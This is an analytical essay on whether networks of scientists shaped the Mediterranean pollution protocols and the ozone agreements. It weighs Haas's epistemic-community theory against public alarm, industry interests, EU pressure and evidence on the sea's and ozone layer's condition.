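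Two ships had dumped the waste, and one of the first two protocols dealt with dumping from ships. Oil spills, the most visible form of pollution, were a main concern of the other. Public anger and expert advice both favored action on these subjects, so the content of the 1976 protocols cannot show which of them moved governments. The 1980 protocol is better evidence that scientists influenced governments, because they had shown that land was the main source of the pollution.

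Local people also objected to pollution from the land, but even a determined issue public could fail without the authorities' support. From 1963, fishermen mobilised against a plan to discharge a different red mud, from alumina production, into the sea off Cassis, near Marseille. *Quels cadres d'action collective contre les boues et poussières rouges* (2019) recounts that the discharge began in 1966 all the same.

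Most people around the sea may have paid little attention to pollution partly because some businesses wanted it that way. In his later chapter, Haas writes that the tourism industry vigorously opposed any public admission of environmental risk. He also thinks that uncertainty about domestic support helped the plan. Politicians who could not tell who would back or oppose pollution control took gambles they would probably have avoided if they had foreseen how strongly industry would resist. On this account, the lack of public debate helped the scientists because ministers committed themselves before opponents had organised.

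### Alarm on the Algerian coast

Algeria is the most important case for Haas's argument and also the one where local alarm is hardest to discount. Zinc killed shellfish at Ghazaouet in 1975, and waste from pulp and paper production killed fish at Mostaganem in 1976. Fertiliser and petrochemical plants also killed fish at Annaba, Arzew and Skikda. People on the coast saw discoloured water and tar balls on the beaches, and *Do regimes matter?* acknowledges that they became alarmed.

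The two incidents for which Haas gives dates took place before Algeria accepted the 1980 protocol, so worry about angry fishermen might have led a government to change its position. Haas nevertheless denied that sudden, visible changes in the environment explained which governments changed their minds. He attributed the changes to the strength of the scientists in each country.

The state of the harbours gives Haas some support. They were filthy in 1972, when the government was still hostile, so visible pollution was not enough to change its position. A fisherman at Ghazaouet could see that the shellfish had died, but somebody had to identify zinc as the cause. Much of what Haas knew about these incidents came from the Algerian researcher Ali Bakalem, who presented some of his work at a 1980 workshop that UNEP helped to sponsor. Public alarm gave more force to the scientists' findings, which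 identified a cause that a ministry could act on.

The alarm was also local. Nothing in Haas's evidence suggests that Algerians living far from these towns were thinking about marine pollution, or that the government faced a national campaign. A worried minority on the coast is compatible with the weak claim, but records showing that officials had acted to calm these towns would count against the strong claim.

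### Did green governments create the scientists' jobs?

The marine scientists may have gained their posts because governments already wanted to act on pollution. The Stockholm conference, held three years before the Med Plan, makes this a serious possibility. It led most of the world's governments to designate some kind of environmental body, if only to write the national reports it required.

The Stockholm conference can explain why these bodies existed, but not as easily why their influence differed. Almost every Mediterranean government had the same prompt in 1972, yet some ended up with an agency that could influence other ministries and others with one that existed largely in name. Something within each country must account for the difference, which could have been the scientists or a president who had independently decided that pollution mattered. Haas's comparison does not separate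 these two explanations, and this is the most serious gap in his case.

Algeria gives Haas's argument some support, because its government was openly hostile to pollution control before it appointed the scientists. But the government had reasons for appointing them, and it may already have been reconsidering its position. Haas would have needed the minutes of its meetings to rule that out.

Haas himself described the Mediterranean as a case in which one would most expect a knowledge-based explanation to work. Its success there therefore supports the theory only modestly, and provides little evidence about issues on which ministers already have strong opinions and industries have well-prepared lawyers.

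### How far the scientists got without the public

The Mediterranean case contradicts the strong claim that experts can shape policy without broad public concern. Jacques Cousteau, the French undersea explorer and film-maker, had alarmed the region's leaders with warnings about the sea before scientists gained much influence over policy, and this was partly why the leaders sought advice. Later research found that the sea was not as close to dying as people had thought in the early 1970s, but by then the negotiations were well under way. Without the publicity, leaders might have taken much longer to consult the experts.

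The evidence supports a weaker claim, that after an early public alarm, scientists with access to government widened an agreement and won over some reluctant states without a sustained mass campaign. Cousteau's warnings can explain why leaders became worried about the Mediterranean, but not why they went beyond oil slicks to address sewage and factory waste, or why Algeria and Egypt overcame their suspicion of the North while Italy, despite its many scientists, was slow to act. The experts' beliefs and their posts in government explain these things better than French power, the inducements on offer or any known pressure from voters. It is still unclear whether the reluctant states would have changed their positions anyway, a few years later and for their own reasons.

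In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett (2008) examined monitoring data and policy documents and interviewed scientists. They found that an epistemic community could explain how the Med Plan came about but not how it was operating by the time of their study.

In Israel, at least, the government could sign commitments without a large environmental movement, but it often took campaigners to make it keep them. Weinthal and Parag (2003), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Backward*, studied environmental organisations that campaigned on Mediterranean pollution and coastal management. Where these groups took action, they often succeeded in forcing the government and businesses to honour the commitments. Haas had found only four small environmental groups in the country when the commitments were new.

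## Did the Mediterranean agreements make the sea cleaner?

Haas's definition of compliance did not require cleaner water, so his explanation of why governments complied with the Med Plan could be right even if the sea were as dirty as it was in 1975. But most people who want governments to listen to marine scientists want this in order to protect the sea. The evidence on the sea's condition is patchy, but for about the first 25 years it points to gains along some coasts and no general recovery.

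### Safer beaches and a stable sea

*Do regimes matter?* reports that about 33% of Mediterranean beaches were unsafe for swimming in 1976 but only 20% were ten years later. Governments had built sewage treatment plants in the meantime. Haas thought that pollution in the sea as a whole had stayed roughly stable since the early 1970s, but he admitted that the data on industrial pollutants were anecdotal.

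Beaches are a poor guide to industrial pollution. Sewage bacteria die within days in seawater, so a beach can recover soon after a town starts treating its sewage. Pollutants that don't break down stay in the water much longer. If the sea takes about 100 years to renew its water, only about 1% of a dissolved pollutant flows out each year. Suppose the sea holds 1,000 tonnes of it and factories add 40 tonnes a year. About 10 tonnes flow out, so the sea gains 30. If governments then halve the discharges to 20 tonnes, the sea still gains about 10 tonnes the next year (ignoring whatever sinks to the seabed), so measured pollution keeps rising even though the policy has cut discharges.

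A stable level of pollution may also be an achievement because the towns, hotels and factories around the Mediterranean grew during these years, and without new controls their waste would have grown too. The effect of an agreement is the difference between actual pollution and what it would have been without the agreement.

Nobody can observe how polluted the sea would have been without the agreement. Suppose pollution stood at 100 on some index in both the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, but would have risen to 150 if every town and factory had kept its old habits. Some resorts would have built sewage plants anyway to keep their tourists, so the Med Plan can't be credited with preventing the whole 50-point rise. If those plants alone would have held the index at 120, the Med Plan prevented a rise of only 20 points, and if they would have held it at 100, the plan made no difference.

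Frantzi, in *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness*, thinks governments would quite likely have taken some of these measures anyway, including building some of the sewage plants. She also summarises the work of Jon Birger Skjærseth, who was unconvinced that the regime had changed polluters' behaviour. He pointed out that economic change, new technology and natural variation all affect the state of the sea, and that the European Union required many of the same national laws. Even a before-and-after comparison is difficult, because much of the scarce data was collected only because of the Med Plan, and there is little from the years before it began.

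### Two meanings of effectiveness

In *Distinguishing between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* (2000), Gabriela Kütting argued that scholars of regimes had been using too easy a test. They asked about institutional effectiveness, which is whether an agreement's members cooperate and change their behaviour. By that standard, even a rise in awareness counts as progress. Environmental effectiveness means ending or preventing the damage, so the standard is what protecting the sea requires, not what governments find feasible. If members met every year and filed every report while their discharges doubled, the agreement would still pass the institutional test despite failing the environmental one.

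Kütting concluded that the Med Plan may have been a political success but had not improved the environment to the same degree. She attributed much of this to the texts of the agreements. The first two protocols covered dumping and emergencies but not the oil that tankers routinely released while loading and unloading, although oil was the main worry at the time. MARPOL, a global treaty on pollution from ships, did prohibit such discharges in the Mediterranean, but eight coastal states, including Algeria, Libya and Turkey, had not signed it when she wrote.

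The 1980 protocol on pollution from land specified what kind of limit would apply to which pollutants, but left the actual limits for governments to adopt "progressively". Its regular reviews had not led to any tightening. In 1985 governments agreed on ten targets for the next decade, including a sewage plant for every city of more than 100,000 people, but they never wrote these targets into the treaties.

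Kütting argues convincingly that the rules were weak, but she gives less evidence about the state of the sea. She infers the lack of benefit largely from what the protocols omit, and offers few measurements of her own. Some ministries built sewage plants without a treaty deadline. In 1997 governments also adopted a programme that, according to Frantzi, had more specific limits and dates for pollution from land. But Kütting's distinction still matters, because Haas's comparison of countries tested who influenced governments and can't show whether that influence did any good.

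### What the measurements showed

A long series of measurements from the same places would be the best evidence, but none existed for most pollutants. Selin and VanDeveer (2002), in *Hazardous Substances and the Helsinki and Barcelona Conventions*, cite a study in which the European Environment Agency looked for data on 38 measures of hazardous substances. For the EU's Mediterranean members, which were the richer countries and had the most laboratories, the Med Plan's monitoring programme could supply data on an average of three of these measures.

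The few figures available were mixed. Mercury seemed to be declining in marine life at some polluted spots, and more slowly in the sediment. In marine life, concentrations of the pesticide DDT and of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, were generally well within World Health Organization guidelines, though DDT was high near the mouth of the Rhône. All the Mediterranean countries had banned DDT, but it is hard to credit the Med Plan with that, since the countries around the Baltic had banned it too, in the 1970s.

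Sewage was the worst problem. About 60% of urban wastewater still went untreated in the late 1990s, and this was common on both the northern and southern shores. Repeated studies had suggested that poor sewage treatment cost more, in illness and lost tourism, than treatment plants would.

That last finding fits poorly with the account of expert influence in which officials build a plant once they learn that its benefits exceed its cost. Officials here had the studies but often did not build the plants. One likely reason is that studies can change what a government thinks is worth doing without changing who has to pay for it. A city has to find the money for the plant, while much of the gain goes to hotel owners and bathers.

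These figures cover only the regime's first quarter-century. They don't reflect any treatment plants that cities have built since, or Cyprus, Malta, Slovenia and Croatia joining the EU.

### Were scientists still in charge?

Haas expected institutions to preserve the experts' influence after the initial alarm faded. The institutions did survive. The Med Plan has kept its secretariat in Athens, and its research and monitoring programme, MED POL, has run in successive phases since 1975. But the institutions' survival does not show whether scientists were still directing policy through them.

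Frantzi and Lovett found that an epistemic community could explain the regime's origins but not its later operation, which suggests that scientists had less influence once the regime was running. They were sensible to check official documents against interviews, because the documents can overstate the role of science, and scientists may have their own reasons to complain of neglect.

Kütting helps explain the finding. MED POL produced many reports but had no useful connection to the people who wrote the rules, and governments did not act on its results, whatever their quality. Money was also short. Governments had agreed on 13 projects by 1976, but researchers completed only two. A second programme, for practical projects on the coast, dated from 1977 but did not start its priority work until the late 1980s.

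Kütting also notes that the list of substances in the 1980 protocol drew on European Community law and on similar rules for the north-east Atlantic. This slightly weakens the earlier case for the Mediterranean scientists. They had shown that pollution from land mattered most, and so can still take credit for the protocol's subject, but the choice of chemicals owed a good deal to rules from elsewhere. (Other scientists may well have had a hand in those.)

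The strongest evidence against lasting expert influence comes from Algeria and Egypt, the two countries whose conversion Haas thought his theory explained best. According to Selin and VanDeveer, both countries, along with Turkey, responded to the Med Plan's science in the 1970s and 1980s by passing basic environmental laws and setting up agencies to control pollution, but little further policy or enforcement followed after the 1980s. Selin and VanDeveer blame stagnant or declining administrative capacity and think that such states often remained committed to the goals. If so, the experts had not lost the argument, but the ministries where they had won posts could do little.

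The regime kept governments cooperating in a region with many conflicts, and it built up scientific skills in the south. Neither test of effectiveness measures these achievements well. Frantzi finds it ironic that a network of scientists left a legacy that is "diplomatic rather than scientific".

### Did weak public attention slow enforcement?

Signing a protocol takes one decision, for which a minister can take credit at a conference, but enforcing it takes thousands more over many years, most of them unwelcome to some factory or town council. If few people are watching, a government can avoid making those decisions with little political risk. Low public concern might therefore help experts obtain an agreement but also make it easier for governments to neglect it.

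The Baltic's coastal states signed their own convention in 1974, despite the Cold War divide between them. By 2002 their rules on hazardous substances covered more chemicals and demanded larger cuts than the Mediterranean ones, yet Selin and VanDeveer found that the Baltic states had complied better. One reason they suggest is that the Baltic had many environmental networks pressing officials to act, while the Mediterranean had few if any of comparable reach. Regional news media also covered the Baltic ministers' conferences, and regular reviews of what each country had done could embarrass those that had done too little.

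The Mediterranean itself offers some similar evidence. Weinthal and Parag found that campaigners in Israel often had to force the government to honour the agreements it had signed. The legal scholar Evangelos Raftopoulos, cited by Frantzi, attributed the Blue Plan study's failure to get its results across to the wider public mainly to poor communication. Undemocratic governments such as those of Libya and Syria faced no pressure at home to do better.

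However, none of this measures how much the public cared. A network of campaigners can be busy while most people ignore the issue, so the Baltic comparison is better evidence that organised minorities matter than that mass concern does. The two seas also differed in leadership. Denmark, Finland, Germany and Sweden often had stricter laws of their own, used the Baltic regime to raise standards further east, and paid for some of the work. No Mediterranean country led in this way, and much of the pressure came from UNEP, which had very limited resources.

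Cost alone could explain much of the delay. A 1993 estimate put the cost of carrying out the Med Plan's commitments in France, Greece, Italy and Spain at almost $20 billion. For most of the 1990s, the Med Plan's own budget was well below the $10 million a year that its members were supposed to contribute, so national governments had to provide nearly all the money. According to Kütting, Baruch Boxer argued in 1983 that marine pollution was not a high priority and that governments had no interest in gathering data they would then have to act on at great expense. If he was right, cost and inattention reinforced each other, because poor monitoring hid how much governments would have to spend.

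Some governments could not have enforced the rules even if the public had paid attention. Albania and Bosnia were trying to avoid state collapse or recover from it. Lebanon and Algeria, which both went through civil wars, had long lacked the administrative capacity. Enforcement required inspectors and working courts, which training more marine chemists did not provide.

Greece, Italy and Spain are more revealing because war and state collapse can't explain their record. They had elected governments and far more money than Algeria, yet their public spending on the environment was flat for much of the 1990s and sometimes fell. They did more as EU officials gained stronger powers to enforce environmental law. By 2002, according to Selin and VanDeveer, EU law rather than the Med Plan generally determined policy on hazardous substances in these countries and in France. Countries hoping to join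 the EU, such as Cyprus and Malta, also sped up their environmental legislation. Turkey's policy became stricter while its government actively sought membership and stalled when its interest faded.

Changes in scientific advice don't easily explain Turkey's record, and public concern about the sea is unlikely to have risen and fallen in step with the membership talks. The simpler explanation is that governments enforced the rules when someone could penalize them for not doing so. An attentive public can do that, but the European Commission could do it even when most Greeks or Spaniards weren't paying attention to the sea.

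The Commission's power to press for cleaner water in Greece or Spain may still have depended on public concern in countries far from the Mediterranean. The EU's Mediterranean members rarely led the push for stricter environmental standards, but voters further north sometimes cared about the environment. Frantzi mentions West Germany, which in the 1980s went from blocking international action on acid rain to leading it as the Green Party gained electoral strength.

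## What did experts do to bring about the ozone agreements?

The ozone layer was a less favourable case for Haas's theory than the Mediterranean. The countries that made most of the harmful chemicals were rich, and their manufacturers employed scientists capable of challenging the experts. Le Prestre suspected that experts in some developing countries had won only because nobody could challenge them, but experts in these rich countries could not win that way.

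Between 1985 and 1990, governments went from promising to study ozone depletion to agreeing to eliminate the main chemicals responsible. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials influenced the timing and strictness of the controls. He drew on files from UNEP and the US State Department, and on more than thirty-five interviews conducted between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP is based.

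Haas interviewed people who wanted controls, but also executives at DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, and officials at the US budget office and the Interior Department, where the proposed treaty met resistance. These interviews have the same weakness as the Mediterranean ones, because people were again recalling a success.

### The chemistry and the first warning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) hardly react with anything, which made them useful in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. It also lets them drift up intact to the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the planet's ozone (O₃). Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. In the stratosphere, this light splits chlorine atoms (Cl) off the CFCs, and two reactions follow:

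Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy thousands before it bonds with something else. The most common CFCs last about fifty to a hundred years, so they keep releasing chlorine long after factories stop making them.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described this danger in *Nature* in June 1974. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had already detected CFCs in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed, and he valued them as a way to show what it could do. Because he assumed CFCs were harmless, he lacked the causal belief that would have given him a reason to ask for a policy.

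The first controls were national. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1980 the European Community froze its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and told its members to cut the use of these CFCs in spray cans by 30%.

After that the case for further controls seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was 2–4%, largely because chemists had measured the reaction rates better. The scientists published results that undermined the case for regulation, which a group campaigning for regulation would have had little reason to do. This is limited evidence for Haas's distinction between experts and interest groups.

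The estimates were also unstable because the models were so complicated. According to Haas, at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light take place in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 of these or fewer. The results also depended heavily on how fast emissions were assumed to grow, so two teams that agreed on the chemistry could still give a minister very different forecasts. In one comparison, the projected health effects were 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year instead of 1.2%. Over a century, the usual span of these models, emissions would grow to 3.3 times their starting level at the lower rate and almost 12 times at the higher one.

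### Who belonged to the community

UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists fourteen named people and unnamed staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whom Haas counted as members.

| Where they worked | Members |
|---|---|
| US universities | Sherwood Rowland, Mario Molina, Ralph Cicerone, Michael McElroy, Steve Wofsy |
| NASA, the US space agency | Robert Watson, Richard Stolarski |
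| EPA | Lee Thomas, its administrator, and officials working on air and international affairs |
| US State Department | John Negroponte, Richard Benedick |
| UNEP | Mostafa Tolba, its executive director, and Peter Usher |
| Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, West Germany | Paul Crutzen |
| British Antarctic Survey | Joseph Farman |

The community on this list was international, but ten of its fourteen members worked in the United States and only two in Western Europe, where the main opposition to strict controls came from.

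The list also fits Haas's definition poorly. Benedick and Negroponte were diplomats and Thomas ran a regulatory agency, so none of them could claim authority on atmospheric chemistry. If officials join the community by supporting controls, it will have allies in high office by definition. It is safer to treat the scientists and technical staff as the experts, and the three senior American officials as people they persuaded. On that reading, the experts had less power of their own, but their success in persuading officials is better evidence for the theory.

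### One assessment instead of many

UNEP's governing council started talks on an ozone treaty in the early 1980s, but the talks soon stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFCs from spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, monitoring and exchanging information but did not limit CFCs. They also agreed to keep working towards a protocol that might do so. The convention gave scientists an official reason to collaborate.

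Meanwhile, Watson was organising a joint international review of the science. In a 1995 interview, published as *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015), he explains how people came to see a single international assessment as necessary for progress on ozone policy. When several national reports disagree, a government can quote whichever one suits it, and officials spend their time on the differences. Governments can't pick and choose in this way when there is one report with authors from many countries.

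The result was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. NASA coordinated it, and the sponsors included UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the European Commission and the West German research ministry. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), his history of the negotiations, Benedick stresses its finding that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in a decade. The assessment also projected that, even if emissions stayed at their 1980 rate, the world would lose about 9% of its ozone in the second half of the 21st century.

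Europeans had helped write the assessment, so their governments could not easily dismiss it as American. UNEP had used the same tactic when it paid North African laboratories to measure pollution in the Mediterranean. But the ozone experts were building agreement among themselves as well as presenting it to governments.

### How the American position took shape

In 1986 the EPA and UNEP published the papers from a joint conference on how ozone loss would affect health, crops and climate. Chemists could tell officials how much ozone would disappear, but a government deciding whether to regulate an industry also had to know how much harm that loss would do.

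Staff at the EPA and the State Department then wrote the American negotiating position, which the State Department issued on 3 November 1986. It called for an early freeze on the most harmful chemicals, followed by scheduled cuts until only uses without a substitute remained, and for regular reviews based on new science. Less than two years earlier, in Vienna, American negotiators had asked for little more than a ban on spray cans.

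The best evidence for Haas's claim about stringency is that the United States opened the talks by asking for the near-elimination of CFCs. This made any compromise likely to be stricter than if it had repeated its old proposal. The position also followed the experts' causal belief that chlorine destroys ozone. On that view, a CFC does the same damage whether it came from a spray can or a refrigerator, so a treaty should limit the total.

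The same reasoning influenced how the position measured a country's use of CFCs. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* gives the formula:

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

If a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 10, exports 30 and destroys 5, its consumption is 75 tonnes. The exported 30 tonnes count towards the consumption of the countries that buy them, so the total includes every shipment between treaty members.

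### Comparing models before the talks

Negotiators met in Geneva in December 1986 and in Vienna the following February without agreeing on how deep the cuts should be. Delegates who opposed deep cuts could still point out that different models produced different results.

UNEP responded by calling a scientific meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, in April 1987, just before the third round of talks. The meeting was meant to compare what the various models predicted for a set of possible controls. If one team assumes growth of 1.2% and another 2.5%, their forecasts will differ even if their chemistry is identical. Having both teams test the same policy removes that source of disagreement, so any remaining difference must come from the models themselves.

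The remaining gaps were small enough for Tolba to use the results when the negotiators met in Geneva later that month. He told them that opponents of controls could no longer hide behind scientific disagreement. Tolba was a microbiologist by training, but here he acted as a go-between, making sure the modellers' conclusions reached the delegates while they were still bargaining.

The comparison fits Haas's theory well, since agreement among experts removed a reason for delay. But governments still had to decide how much risk to accept, and a minister who believed every model could still think a freeze was enough.

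### The dispute in Washington

By the spring of 1987, the fiercest argument over the American position was within the Reagan administration. Officials at the Interior Department, the budget office and elsewhere thought the State Department and the EPA had committed the country to costly regulation without proper scrutiny, and they tried to reopen the decision.

In May the *Washington Post* reported that the administration might favour hats and sunglasses over limits on CFCs. The press attributed the idea to Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior. Haas was later assured that someone from another department, not Hodel, had made the remark at a budget office briefing.

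Scientists from NASA and other agencies briefed the doubters on the evidence, and the EPA supplied its estimates of the harm. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs, mainly because controls would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The economists were outside Haas's community, and their support mattered because they had no stake in atmospheric research. In June President Reagan approved instructions that kept the main parts of the position.

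Access to friendly officials helped the experts only up to a point. Those officials could draft and issue the position while other departments paid little attention, but they could not protect it once those departments objected. The experts then had to win a dispute that the president would decide.

Others also pressed for a strong treaty. Senator John Chafee had introduced bills to control CFCs, and at a hearing in May 1987 he asked Benedick whether the bills had helped in the negotiations. Benedick said they had. Foreign governments that doubted the administration's resolve had to consider that Congress might act alone and restrict imports.

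### What governments agreed in Montreal and London

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. According to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), Tolba's persuasion initially brought 24 countries and the European Economic Community into the agreement. It took effect on 1 January 1989, and governments tightened it in London in June 1990.

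| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, phase-out by 2000 |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1992 | 50% cut by 1995, phase-out by 2000 except for essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Phase-out by 2005 |
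| Developing countries | Ten-year delay if they used little | The same delay, and a fund to help pay their costs |

The 1987 limits applied to groups of chemicals, not to each one separately. The Protocol gave every chemical a weight according to how much ozone a tonne of it would destroy compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 had a weight of 1 and CFC-113, a solvent used to clean electronics, had a weight of 0.8. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore had a total of

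(100 × 1) + (50 × 0.8) = 140

and a 50% cut meant getting down to 70 by any mixture it liked. It could give up spray cans first and keep its solvents. Only atmospheric chemists could have supplied the weights, so on this point the text of the treaty bears the experts' mark more clearly than anything in the Mediterranean protocols.

The 50% figure was a bargain among governments and did not follow from any model. The United States had asked for near-elimination, the European Community had been willing to consider a freeze and a cut of perhaps 20%, and the negotiators settled in between. But the experts can take much of the credit for making deep cuts the subject of the negotiation.

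### Why Britain moved later

Britain had excellent atmospheric scientists. Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe springtime ozone losses over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention. Yet in 1987 the British government was among the most reluctant in Europe to accept deep cuts.

The way advice reached ministers may partly explain this. In Washington, people who shared the scientists' view wrote the negotiating position themselves. In London, scientists reported to the Department of the Environment through the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, whose first report appeared only in 1987, when the negotiations were well advanced. Farman had made the most important discovery of the decade, but he worked for a research institute and had no part in setting policy. His position resembled that of Italy's marine scientists, who were numerous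 but had no effective ministry to work through.

British ministers later changed their position. The review group published a second report in 1988, and a House of Lords committee examined the Protocol the same year. That autumn Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister and a chemist by training, took up the issue in public. Her government held an international conference on the ozone layer in March 1989 and hosted the negotiations of 1990. This order of events is consistent with experts having persuaded ministers, but ministers may have had other motives, such as the growing electoral appeal of environmental policies.

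Britain's reluctance mattered less in 1987 than it might have because Britain left the committee that drafted the Community's position before the final talks. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* explains that this committee consisted of the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers, who each served for six months. Britain had held the chair in the second half of 1986, so it left the committee in July 1987. The members were then Belgium, Denmark and West Germany, which were readier to accept strict controls. Britain could still block a decision in the full committee, which worked by consensus, but it no longer helped write the first draft. Had the final talks taken place six months earlier, the Protocol might well have been weaker even with the same experts and evidence.

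Haas thought the experts' most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the conditions under which other governments and companies had to decide. Many governments may therefore have accepted the Protocol without learning much from the scientists. They could see that the largest economy wanted controls and that the treaty would restrict trade with countries outside it. Experts started the process, but its success depended a good deal on American power, and a similar network based in a small country would probably have achieved less.

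### The evidence that came after the signing

The 1987 Protocol looks more remarkable because governments signed it before scientists had established what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. The models compared in Würzburg had not predicted the losses because they left out reactions that take place on the surfaces of cloud particles in extreme cold. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter in Edward Parson's history of the regime, confirms this order of events, placing the Antarctic losses among the major changes in scientific understanding that followed the Protocol's adoption.

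Research aircraft were flying into the Antarctic stratosphere while the delegates met in Montreal. The results, published two weeks after the signing, linked the ozone loss to chlorine. In October McElroy told Congress that there was no longer any reason to doubt that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible, and he called for immediate further cuts. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere.

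Policy then moved quickly. Lee Thomas called for a total ban on CFCs in September 1988, the twelve members of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989, and 93 countries accepted the London phase-out in June 1990.

The 1987 Protocol is therefore better evidence for Haas's theory than the stricter 1990 agreement. In 1987 officials acted on forecasts they could not check, so it mattered a great deal whom they trusted. By 1990 the measurements were alarming enough to persuade officials who did not particularly trust the network, and manufacturers had begun to develop substitutes. Experts still had to make and explain the measurements, but their shared beliefs and contacts in government probably made less difference to the outcome.

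By then the experts had gained a permanent place in the regime. The Protocol required governments to review its limits in the light of new evidence, and the parties set up expert panels to advise on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Canan and colleagues call this approach "start and strengthen", and emphasise that the panels' advice went directly to the member countries, without political editing. Stephen Andersen, a co-author, helped to run the technology panel, so the praise is partly an insider's. But MED POL, the Mediterranean monitoring programme, had no comparable channel to the people who wrote the rules, and those rules hardly changed for years.

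The technology panel also determined whether an industry could manage without a given chemical, a question atmospheric scientists could not answer. It recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs, and its committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents and other uses. Money also mattered. *International ozone policies effective international cooperation* (2012) considers the regime innovative in how it persuaded developing countries to join, although developed countries had caused most of the damage.

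### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone agreements pass both tests that Kütting applied to the Med Plan. Members have changed their behaviour, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Every country has ratified the Protocol. When members met in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat said they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

Recovery is slow because the old CFCs are still breaking down. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 assessment by WMO and UNEP, which projects that, if current policies remain in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.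 These assessments appear every four years and grew out of the one that Watson organised in 1985. Hundreds of scientists contribute to them. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was unusually weak, with an ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The next year's hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic, had prolonged the losses. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square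 miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. Judging the treaty requires a comparison like his, which holds the weather constant and changes only the chemicals, but nobody could make one for the Mediterranean.

An exemption in the Protocol is now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, identify emissions from these uses as a cause of delay. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could set the recovery back by up to a decade.

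## How much did public alarm and industry interests contribute to the ozone agreements?

Haas's explanation of the ozone agreements has two main rivals. One is that frightened shoppers and voters pushed governments to act. The other is that DuPont stopped resisting controls once it could profit from them.

Timing helps to separate the influence of experts, public alarm and industry. If public alarm drove policy, public attention should have risen before governments acted and been greatest where they acted first. If industry drove policy, controls should have followed the companies' changes of position and suited their plans.

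### American shoppers and the spray can

Molina and Rowland's warning of June 1974 got little publicity at first. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, that changed in September, when the American Chemical Society heard it at its national conference. Congress began hearings before the end of the year. During 1975, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, Oregon banned them from spray cans, and New York made companies label the cans that contained them.

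DuPont ran a well-financed campaign against restrictions. It said that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. It asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists tested the theory, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a packed news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the falling demand to consumer pressure and estimate that it put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. They don't say how many shoppers changed brands, so some companies may have acted because they expected trouble. Either way, demand for CFCs in sprays was falling well before the federal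 ban of 1978.

Expert agreement can't explain the aerosol ban, because experts did not yet agree. Many of Rowland's colleagues thought he was an extremist at the time. One great advantage of the ban was that manufacturers could replace the gas in spray cans fairly easily.

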